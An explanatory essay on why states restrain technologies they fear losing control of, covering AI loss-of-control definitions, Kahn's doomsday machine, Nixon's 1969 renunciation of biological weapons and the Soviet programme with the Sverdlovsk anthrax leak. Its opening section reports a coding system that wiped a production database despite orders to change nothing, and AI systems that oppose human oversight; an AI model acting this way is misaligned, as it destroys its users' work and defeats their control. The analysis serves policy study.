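# When states limit a technology because they fear losing control of it: biological weapons, nuclear alert and advanced AI

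## What does it mean for a state to fear losing control of its own technology?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His reason, given in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), was that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". This is an unusual reason for a state to limit a weapon or other technology, because the danger comes from the state's own arsenal and would exist even if no enemy attacked.

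Restraint is a state's choice, alone or by agreement, not to build, deploy or use a technology it could have. One reason for restraint is the control motive, which is an owner's fear of the harm it would itself suffer if it lost control of its technology. Loss of control means that a technology has effects, or takes actions, that its owners did not order and cannot promptly stop. Both conditions must hold. An artillery shell that lands short is not a loss of control, because although nobody ordered it to land there, the harm is over in an instant and the crew can stop firing. Nor is a bombing campaign that kills far more civilians than anyone expected, because the government that ordered it can end it. Controllability is the degree to which a technology's owner can direct, limit and stop its effects.

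### Three ways of losing control

A weapon's effects can spread. Gas drifts back when the wind turns, and a contagious disease can reach the attacker's own troops, or a neutral country, weeks after its release. Harm to bystanders counts towards the control motive so far as it also harms the owner, because the disease spreads back home or neutral countries become enemies. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worried about neutrals for roughly this reason. *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings (Wohlstetter, 2010), quotes him on the many people who "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

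A weapon can also go off by accident, or someone can use it without authority. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes, as Jervis notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Theft is also a form of unauthorized use. False alarms fit less neatly because the president orders the launch, but a president who means to retaliate against an attack that isn't coming ends up striking first.

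Finally, the system itself may act against its operators' intentions. This is what "loss of control" usually means in writing on artificial intelligence, though a policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions developed through wide consultation. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European definition is much broader. It would include the case of a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, which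 the report's definition would exclude because regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues instead proposed three degrees of loss of control, and classified scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. Its losses stay below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national-level risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction.

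The scheme rests on limited evidence. Stix and colleagues drew 40 scenarios from 130 works and could make rough dollar estimates of the cost of only 12, four of which end in extinction. They also used the same estimate for persistence as for severity, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief. The meaning of the labels has already shifted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the bounded degree as low in persistence, which sounds much milder than "difficult to contain". Still, the vocabulary helps explain why a state might limit a technology. A government has little reason to forgo a valuable technology over deviations, but it might do so over the two worse degrees.

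Loss of control can be classified by more than its severity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick takeover from a slow accumulation of vulnerabilities that reaches a trigger point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, so people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence.

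These distinctions affect what a state is likely to fear. A cabinet can picture a system that defies its operators because it resembles a weapon that misfires. In passive loss, the state gives up control through a series of delegations that each look sensible, and in a sense it ordered every one. It is hard to see what event in that process would frighten a government into stopping.

### Motives that look the same from outside

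States also limit technologies for several reasons other than fear of losing control of them. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would end the state's worry.

| Motive | What the state fears | What would remove the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Harm to itself from a technology it cannot direct or stop | A reliable way to limit and stop the technology |
| Humanitarian | The suffering the weapon causes to others, civilians above all | A version that spares them |
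| Fear of retaliation | An enemy's deliberate reply | An enemy with no means of replying |
| Low military value | Money and effort wasted on a weapon that does little | A task the weapon does better than its alternatives |
| Fear of spread | Other states or groups acquiring the technology | A secure monopoly |
| Regime security | Its own people using the technology to inform themselves or to organise | A censored version |

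Concern for regime security is easily confused with fear of losing control of a technology, mainly because the word "control" is used for both. A government that blocks a messaging service fears that the service, working as designed, will weaken its hold on the population. Officials may speak of "controllable" technology in either sense, and only the context shows which they mean.

Humanitarian language is easier to spot, at least in public. In the same 1969 speech, Nixon called the use of chemical weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which was not his objection to biological weapons. Fear of retaliation is also fairly distinct in principle from fear of losing control. Retaliation happens because an enemy decides to inflict harm, so the remedy is to deter or disarm the enemy, whereas a plague can spread back to the country that released it without any enemy decision.

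Low military value is hard to separate from fear of losing control, because the same technical fact supports both motives. Commanders dislike a weapon with unpredictable effects partly because it might hurt their own side, which is the control motive, and partly because they cannot plan an operation around it, which is a judgement about usefulness. The two could be told apart if a state gave up a weapon it found both useful and frightening, but real decisions are seldom that clear. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's case study *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) traces even that decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how much the control motive added, and whether the state would have made the same decision without it.

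### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn gave the clearest early statement of the view that a weapon can be too uncontrollable to own, however useful it is. It appeared in his essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, and in his book of the same year, *On Thermonuclear War*. He wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, "nonaccident prone" and controllable, then imagined a device that would be better than any rival on every criterion except controllability.

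Kahn's hypothetical doomsday machine would cost about $10 billion and sit thousands of feet underground. Sensors all over the United States would feed a computer, which would destroy the earth if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. Nothing could be more frightening, and the machine would be inexorable because an enemy could hardly destroy it before it fired and no one could lose their nerve at the last moment. It would be persuasive because anyone could understand it, and it would be cheap compared with an ordinary arsenal. Kahn even thought it less likely to go off by mistake than the dispersed missile and bomber forces of the day, since it would have fewer buttons and fewer places where trouble could start, but he added that the remaining risk would still be too high to accept.

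The machine fails on the last criterion, controllability. If deterrence breaks down, it kills too many people and kills them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving the button to political leaders instead of a computer would not solve the problem, because Kahn thought no government would spend billions to hand a few individuals that power over the whole world. Controllability for Kahn therefore covers both whether someone can intervene and how bad the outcome is if no one does. It is separate from accident-proneness, which concerns only how often the system fails. A device that halved the chance of war but multiplied the deaths by ten would raise the expected toll fivefold. Kahn thought the United States and its allies could reluctantly contemplate a war with one or two hundred million deaths, but would hesitate at a system that put one or two billion people at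 risk, even if it made deterrence more reliable.

He also described a more ambitious model, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, which would enforce a published code of forbidden Soviet acts. No code could cover every case unambiguously, and the first disagreement over its meaning would end the world. The machine would be following its instructions exactly, but its owners would have no way to correct it if they had meant something else.

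Kahn reported that in two years of briefings, almost all the senior officers and civilians rejected the device, and only some scientists and engineers found it attractive. This is limited evidence of a real motive, because the machine was imaginary and rejecting it meant giving up nothing. Kahn's own reasons are also mixed. In the passage of his book that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he mentions people's repugnance for a device "aimed at their own population", which is the control motive in its purest form, but he says the "main reason" neither superpower would build one is that both were broadly satisfied with the status quo. His argument implies that a desperate or ambitious state might decide differently.

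Kahn's advice for real arsenals was more demanding. Wohlstetter quotes his view that every nuclear power should fear accidental war enough to accept high running costs and a substantial loss of capability to prevent it. The money and capability a state gives up are a useful measure of the control motive, since a state that gives up neither may not be very afraid.

### An interest that enemies share

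Kahn's list concerns a state and its own weapons. A state can also suffer when its rival loses control, which gives enemies a reason to cooperate. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, is based on this idea. Jervis quotes its opening claim that arms control starts from recognising a common interest "even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". He stresses how odd this sounded at the time, because cold warriors could imagine dealing with Moscow on some matters but expected the conflict to be sharpest over military policy.

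Suppose that whichever side strikes first can destroy much of the other's force before it leaves the ground. A radar screen then shows something that may be missiles or meteors. Waiting for better evidence risks losing the means to retaliate, so the leader on that side feels pressure to fire. The other leader can foresee this and feels pressure to fire first. If neither force is vulnerable, both leaders can wait, and the false alarm passes. Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that "accidents do not cause war"; decisions do, so the remedy is to constrain decisions as well as to prevent accidents. Bombers that stay in the air around the clock may crash more often than bombers on the ground, but they may still make accidental war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely aloft has less need to hurry.

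Each side therefore gains when the other's weapons are secure and firmly under command. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, from the same 1960 issue of *Daedalus*, lists "false alarm, panic, misunderstanding, or loss of control" among the dangers both powers wished to avoid. Schelling wrote that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and he suspected that pretending to trust each other would only get in the way. Kahn, usually the more hawkish of the two, also saw a common interest. He argued in a 1960 magazine article that however hostile the Soviets felt, they too had reason to limit the risk of "unauthorized or irresponsible behavior", though they would try to turn the common threat to their own advantage.

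The historian Francis Gavin (2026) doubts the historical basis for these concerns, arguing in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that accidents and surprise attacks have rarely been the main cause of modern wars. Most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices, and the attack on Pearl Harbor followed a long diplomatic confrontation that both governments knew might end in war. Gavin adds that Schelling, who wanted to reduce these risks, advised leaders in other work to exploit them.

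This bears more on whether the fear was well founded than on whether leaders felt it. Jervis cites Arthur Schlesinger, who wrote that President Kennedy's urgency late in the Cuban crisis was "based on fear, not of Khrushchev's intention, but human error". Jervis has a different reservation, which may be more serious for restraint. Wars also start because a state looks weak, so a government that thinks its rival is aggressive may recognise the shared interest in avoiding accidents and still refuse to slow its forces down, for fear of inviting an attack.

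### Four tests of motive

A decision can have several motives, and officials choose their public reasons with an audience in mind, so speeches alone can't show why a state limited a technology. Four questions help identify its motives.

1. What do internal documents say? Confidential papers show which arguments officials used on one another. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, for example, lists declassified memoranda from 1969 in which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called for a review of the American programmes. Officials also write memoranda to win arguments, so even these show what they expected to persuade a colleague, which may differ from what they privately believed.

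2. When did the decision come? Restraint that follows an accident, or new evidence that effects spread further than anyone had thought, suggests the control motive. If it follows the arrival of a better weapon, low military value is the likelier explanation. A rival's acquisition of the same weapon points to retaliation, and a public outcry to humanitarian pressure or plain politics.

3. What did the state keep? A government that fears losing control should give up the uncontrollable versions and keep whatever it can direct and stop, along with its defences. Nixon kept research on immunisation and other protection against disease. A state that renounces first use but holds on to its stockpile is behaving as though it fears retaliation, or wants to threaten it.

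4. Did restraint hold when the rival did not reciprocate? A germ that can infect its owner's population can do so whether or not the enemy has germs of its own, so a strong control motive should survive a rival's refusal to follow. The test is less decisive for nuclear alert, where slowing down alone may leave a force open to attack and so make its commanders more nervous. If a state abandons its restraint as soon as the rival presses ahead, the fear of losing control may have been real, but the fear of falling behind was stronger.

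## Did the United States give up biological weapons because they could not be controlled?

The United States began work on germ weapons in 1942, and by 1969 its army could produce and spray the agents of several diseases. *Biological warfare* (2000), a book review by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, lists what the army had stockpiled. The lethal agents were anthrax and tularemia bacteria. The microbes that cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis were meant to make people too ill to fight. The stockpile also included two toxins (poisons made by living things), the lethal botulinum and an incapacitating staphylococcal enterotoxin. The army kept bomblets and spray tanks full of these agents in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where it had built a fermentation plant in 1953.

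Officials who reviewed this arsenal in 1969 found it modest. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), counted only eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles ready to carry germs. It put the programme's cost at $36.4 million a year, including $29.4 million for research. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stockpiles were "in terms of pounds, not tons". Such quantities can still do great harm when the agent multiplies in its victims. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, notes that the Pentagon's inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax.

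The military had also tested germs in the open air. In Operation Shady Grove in 1964, a Skyhawk attack aircraft released clouds of infectious bacteria over the mid-Pacific in 20 night-time tests. Five tugboats carried caged monkeys in a line that stretched up to 100 miles downwind. Tucker recounts that in the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. He takes this as proof that germs could have been used to attack the populations of whole cities.

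### From the review to the announcement

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the government's chemical and biological programmes on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of them to grow. Henry Kissinger ordered one on 28 May. The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October, according to the State Department. Meanwhile, the president's Science Advisory Committee finished a separate study, which recommended that the United States renounce offensive germ warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. According to Wampler's summary of the memorandum, DuBridge also wanted any renunciation to be publicised extensively, to overcome public cynicism about American policy.

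Kissinger's National Security Council staff then drew up a summary for a meeting of senior officials on 30 October. They described biological agents as "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even within a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. Retaliation with them would be slow, since the victim would have to notice the attack, deliver a counterattack and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility".

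At the meeting, only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full arsenal. According to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger asked the Joint Chiefs' representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, why the country would need germs if it had already used nuclear weapons. Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction was desired, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

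Vannoy also argued that a strict nuclear arms agreement might one day leave the United States facing a strong Soviet germ arsenal with nothing to match it. He thought incapacitating germs could be useful in capturing an island. One agent would cause a high fever within two to four days, which would last a week or ten days. He acknowledged that some children, elderly people and people who were already ill might die. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, answered that there was little data to show the weapon would work even on an island. He thought an effective chemical incapacitant would be more useful, because it would act quickly and predictably and would not be contagious.

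On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon four options, ranging from a full arsenal to defensive research alone. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the memorandum and the minutes of the next day's National Security Council meeting. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported defensive research alone, and Kissinger recommended it. Wheeler opened by defending the arsenal, saying that it was cheap and that Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, whereas a closed plant would take two to three years to reactivate. DuBridge doubted the value of retaliating with a weapon that might take two weeks to incubate. He added, "We don't know how it spreads and we are unsure about possible epidemics."

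Wheeler soon gave way. He said the Chiefs did not "feel as strongly about BW as about CW" (biological and chemical warfare) and would like a minimal research programme for defence. Laird then said that germs did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them, and by then nobody in the room was arguing for the weapons.

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. Kissinger's order of the same date, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, added two diplomatic steps. The administration would ask the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and would associate itself with a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

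### The toxins

The order did not mention toxins. They come from living things, but they are chemicals, and officials disagreed about whether the new policy's rules on biological weapons or those on chemical weapons covered them. DuBridge thought they belonged with the chemicals, because the defining feature of a biological agent is its ability to replicate. Kissinger ordered a second review on 31 December. Wampler gives the toxin stocks as 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of enterotoxin. The Joint Chiefs considered only the enterotoxin worth further research, but they wanted to reserve the right to develop and stockpile toxins made by any method.

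Laird would have allowed toxins that chemists synthesised, while the State Department wanted to give up all toxins. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and friend of Kissinger's, said at the age of 94 in a Statecraft interview, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, that Kissinger recommended Laird's compromise but Nixon chose the State Department's position. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger, *What Policy for Toxins?*, with a section on the president's authority and credibility. In it he asked, borrowing a line from a Washington Post editorial, how a president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Kissinger later told him that this section was the only part that had mattered to Nixon.

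This is a recollection of a private conversation more than fifty years earlier, but the dates fit. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* places the paper in January 1970, and Nixon renounced toxins the following month. A toxin cannot start an epidemic, so the danger he had described in November can hardly have been his reason for renouncing them.

### Uncontrollable, or merely useless?

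Officials believed that biological weapons were hard to control. The first argument the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed against a lethal arsenal was "Control of the area of effect of known BW agents is uncertain." Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, published by the Office of the Historian as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, describe both the effectiveness and the controllability of the weapons as "admittedly questionable".

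It is harder to show that they were afraid. The secret papers usually list uncontrollability alongside slowness and redundancy, as a reason the weapon would achieve little. Neither the interdepartmental group's objections to a lethal arsenal nor those in Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon include a warning that American germs might infect Americans. In the two meetings, the closest anyone came to such a warning was Kissinger's question about Europe and DuBridge's remark about epidemics. Fear of losing control is more evident in Nixon's announcement than in these papers. He spoke of global epidemics and damage to the health of future generations.

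Nixon may have been more worried than his advisers. Meselson told Statecraft that he gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger passed it to Nixon and it made "a big impression" on the president. This account is second-hand. A speechwriter could also have chosen to mention epidemics because they made a better public case than military inconvenience.

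### Why else might Nixon have done it?

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious alternative explanation. The United States could already destroy any population it wanted to threaten, and Kissinger cited the nuclear deterrent in his memorandum as a reason the country did not need lethal biological weapons. This explains why the United States lost little by renouncing them, but not why it did so when it did, since the army had built the Pine Bluff plant, run the Shady Grove tests and stockpiled biological weapons during two decades in which the country also had nuclear weapons.

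Meselson's own argument was about price. In 1963, as a consultant to the government's arms control agency, he toured Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of germ research, and asked a colonel about a tall building with false windows. The colonel said it was for making anthrax spores, which would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the low price was the problem. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked in the interview. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could afford them, which suited the United States, and a cheap weapon of similar power would give that advantage away.

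On 30 October everyone at the National Security Council review meeting agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and the interdepartmental group thought that a state with even a limited modern industrial base could make crude versions. Yet neither the group nor Kissinger, in his memorandum to Nixon, used proliferation as an argument against a lethal arsenal. Meselson believes he persuaded Kissinger in private, and he may have, but the option papers contain no evidence of it.

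In Tucker's version of the argument, which he finds plausible, Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that germs had little military use, although the trials had shown American planners otherwise. But officials also told one another that germs had little military use, in Top Secret papers that foreign governments were not supposed to see. Tucker was writing in 2000, seven years before the State Department published its collection of documents on the review.

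The war in Vietnam better explains the timing. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas there, including 1,600 tons of tear gas in 18 months, and critics at home and abroad saw this as chemical warfare. Laird's request for a review began by mentioning the criticism, and Wampler believes the administration felt an urgent need to respond to it. On this view, Nixon gave up a weapon he didn't need in the hope of reducing criticism of the ones he was using. He certainly cared about getting credit for the decision. The day after he announced it, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

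Laird worried more specifically that opposition to biological weapons would cost the country its nerve gas. "People who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare," he told the Council, and he warned that the United States was close to losing its chemical capability. He had been trying since the summer to stop officials from using the joint term "CBW", and the first item in Nixon's order abolished the term. Mauroni interprets the meeting similarly, arguing that the president meant to keep and modernise chemical weapons as a deterrent while eliminating the biological programme. This is probably the strongest rival explanation, because the minutes show a cabinet member making the argument to the president a week before the announcement.

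Accidents added to the pressure. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed sheep grazing to the north, 3,000 of them by Tucker's figure. This was a fair example of losing control of a weapon, but the weapon was chemical. Nixon kept chemical weapons, so fear of another Dugway cannot have decided what he gave up. The accident had more influence through Congress. On 4 November 1969 a House–Senate conference cut $10.5 million from research on chemical and biological weapons. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), a law approved on 19 November, six days before Nixon announced his decision, restricted transport and open-air testing.

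*The Biological Weapons Convention* (Nixon Foundation, 2012) credits Meselson with encouraging more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against the further development of biological warfare. A letter to Kissinger of 25 August 1969 (Meselson CBW Archive, 1969) reported that an outside group wanted a very comprehensive study and debate before the administration announced a position. Meselson had unusual access, and the toxin decision suggests that he used it well. But Laird, the State Department and the president's science advisers already favoured the direction he was pushing in November, so it is hard to say how much difference he made then.

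The United States also had diplomatic reasons. According to the *Preface* to a 2007 collection by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the renunciation "was supposed to pave the way" for ratifying the Geneva Protocol and for a convention against biological weapons. Britain had introduced its draft treaty in July, and American diplomats at the United Nations had no settled policy to defend.

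### Contagion and the field trials

Tucker calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". He argues that none of the agents in the stockpile could have caused a global epidemic, because none passed from person to person. Anthrax, the clearest case, kills people who inhale the spores, but they hardly ever infect anyone else.

He is right that Nixon's language does not fit the weapons stored at Pine Bluff, but it fits biological weapons as a class better. The interdepartmental group was more careful than the president and wrote only that "with some agents" disease could spread beyond the people first infected. Nixon was also giving up whatever his laboratories might have developed next, which could have included something contagious. Some diseases also spread without passing directly from person to person. Mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis between horses and people. The United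 States also stocked wheat rust, a crop fungus whose spores blow from field to field, and was replacing 16 tons of it a year. Still, a president who mainly feared a runaway plague could have banned contagious agents and kept the anthrax, and the minutes do not record anyone suggesting this.

The trials raise a separate doubt, because Tucker believes they had shown germs to be fairly predictable across a wide range of weather and terrain. One footnote in the secret papers, in the section on germ weapons by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, supports him. The group wrote that the agents needed large safety zones, but that testing to date had shown that control was possible "under other than a strategic attack".

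The exception matters because Kissinger's staff regarded lethal germs as mainly strategic weapons, for use against whole populations. The footnote therefore leaves control in doubt for the attacks in which the United States was most likely to use them. The Shady Grove trial could not have settled the question. It showed how far a cloud would carry over open sea in a steady breeze and still infect a monkey. That is good evidence that the weapon worked, but a cloud that stays infectious for 60 miles could also reach friendly forces or civilians downwind. The trial could not show what would happen in a city, or once sick people began to travel. DuBridge could therefore tell Nixon, five years after the test, that scientists did not know how the weapon spread.

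### What Nixon kept

The secret order reveals more than the speech because it states what the government meant to continue. Wampler writes that Nixon also ended offensive chemical programmes, but the text Mauroni reprints provides for chemical retaliation and leaves the stocks in Germany in place.

| Weapon | Can it multiply in its victims? | Nixon's decision, 1969–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Germs | Yes | Gave up use and stocks; kept defensive research |
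| Toxins | No | Gave up use and stocks; kept defensive research |
| Lethal and incapacitating chemicals | No | Renounced first use; kept a capability to retaliate with lethal agents |
| Tear gas and herbicides | No | Kept them for use in war |

Apart from the toxins, the United States gave up only agents that multiply, as one would expect from a government worried about control. But these were also the weapons its commanders cared about least. Vannoy had said in October that the Joint Chiefs would fight to retain lethal chemicals, and the country had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Nerve gas also drifts on the wind, but it acts fast and a commander can plan around it. The Chiefs' preference for chemicals suggests that the slowness and unpredictability of germs did count against them, at least as military defects.

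The toxins help to separate the two motives. Toxins cannot cause an epidemic, so fear of one gives no reason to renounce them. Their low military value could explain the decision, and so could the political embarrassment of keeping botulinum after a speech about peace. Both reasons also apply to germs, so on this evidence Nixon could have reached the November decision without any fear of losing control.

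Nixon also did not have to give up much. Kahn's advice on accidental war implies that a state's fear of losing control can be measured by the money and capability it gives up. By that measure the sacrifice was small, since the stocks and the Pine Bluff plant cost about $7 million a year and only part of the research budget was lost. The government did give up the ability to resume production quickly. Kissinger had noted in October that the country could soon be producing weapons again if the plant were kept ready, but by July 1970 Laird was planning to hand both Pine Bluff's production facility and the Fort Detrick laboratories to the health department. The order still allowed work on offensive aspects of germs where defence required it. The Central Intelligence Agency also violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small store that included 100 grams of anthrax, which Senate investigators exposed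 in 1975.

### How much weight does controllability deserve?

Of the four tests of motive, the internal documents support the control explanation most and the timing supports it least. Even the documents, however, mostly treat uncontrollability as a military defect. As for the timing, no germ had escaped, and nothing in the review suggests that scientists had recently discovered a new danger of spread, but the president, the mood in Congress and the war had all changed by 1969.

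Both what Nixon kept and his willingness to act alone fit either a fear of losing control or a low opinion of the weapon. He did not wait for Moscow, even though his advisers knew very little about the Soviet programme and Vannoy had told them that without inspections on the ground they had "zero capability" to detect production. In the written version of his announcement, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said only that the intelligence agencies would go on watching other countries. The Soviet Union later signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but went on making the weapons. A government would act alone in this way if it feared its own germs, but also if it expected to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, as Wheeler told the Council it might have to.

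The difficulty of controlling biological weapons was therefore a contributing reason for giving them up, but not the main one. It helped make them unattractive to the people who might have defended them, and it gave Nixon a public argument that did not also apply to nerve gas or tear gas. Politics and Laird's wish to protect the chemical arsenal mattered more in the decision to act in 1969. If biological weapons had been just as hard to control but also quick and useful in war, the Joint Chiefs would probably have fought to keep them, and the minutes contain no evidence that fear of an epidemic would have been enough to overrule the Chiefs.

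## Why did the same fear not restrain the Soviet Union?

Nixon's renunciation allowed the United States to support a British proposal for a separate treaty banning biological weapons, which diplomats had until then negotiated over together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first but accepted it in 1971. The two superpowers settled the final wording, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. By then the Soviet leadership had already approved work that would violate it. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev agreed to a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme.

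### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them. Members must destroy whatever they already have or convert it to peaceful use.

Whether an activity is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb, and it could use the same fermenter for either. American officials still find it difficult to distinguish some of Iran's permitted medical research and drug production from work that the treaty prohibits, according to the State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025).

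The British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but Leitenberg notes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. American officials saw little military use in biological weapons, so they probably had no strong reason to insist on inspections.

In 1987, members began an annual exchange of information. It is a political commitment, not a legal one, and more than 110 of the 186 members took part in 2024. Later talks on a verification protocol collapsed after the United States withdrew. Meselson, who had joined the American delegation at one of the meetings, told Statecraft that the American drug manufacturers' association had assumed factory visits would hurt its members. The head of Merck later told him that his company would have welcomed them. This is one participant's account, and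 even Merck's head did not want inspectors in the company's research laboratories, where a weapons programme would begin.

### The programme behind the signature

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had a programme. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* lists plague, typhus and cholera among the diseases Soviet scientists assessed in the early years. The scale of the work and the science behind it changed in the 1970s. The government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to work alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

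Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose 2012 history of the programme is the fullest, put its workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, put it at about 60,000. Vladimir Pasechnik, who in 1989 became the first Biopreparat scientist to defect, revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

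Soviet scientists tried to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs that would resist antibiotics and get past vaccines, but in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains. General Wheeler had measured the American stockpile in pounds, while Leitenberg estimates that the seven or eight Soviet plants held in reserve could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

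Alibek also described weapons based on smallpox and plague. Smallpox can pass from person to person, and so can plague when it infects the lungs. The objection to Nixon's speech had been that nothing in the American stockpile could cause a global epidemic. The Soviet Union worked on diseases that might, so it had more reason than the United States to fear its own weapons.

### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

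The Soviet Union lost control of anthrax spores on 2 April 1979, when they escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of the Ural Mountains. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. They soon noticed the mistake but could not recover the spores. People fell ill over the next six weeks.

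Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Two Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States in 1988, and Meselson and other scientists who heard it thought it plausible but short on evidence. In 1992 Meselson was able to take a team to the city. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) describe in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* how they reconstructed the event even though local officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records.

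The team started with a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes, and interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each patient had been that week. Of the 66 patients whose movements they could trace, 60 had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

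The date of exposure was inferred from five victims who lived and worked outside the strip. They were reservists who had attended classes at an army base inside it, starting on the morning of 2 April and going home each evening. Airport weather records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom did so during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later, and tainted meat could hardly have produced this pattern.

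Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They removed three people from the compensation list after pathologists re-examined tissue samples, and added one unidentified man. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

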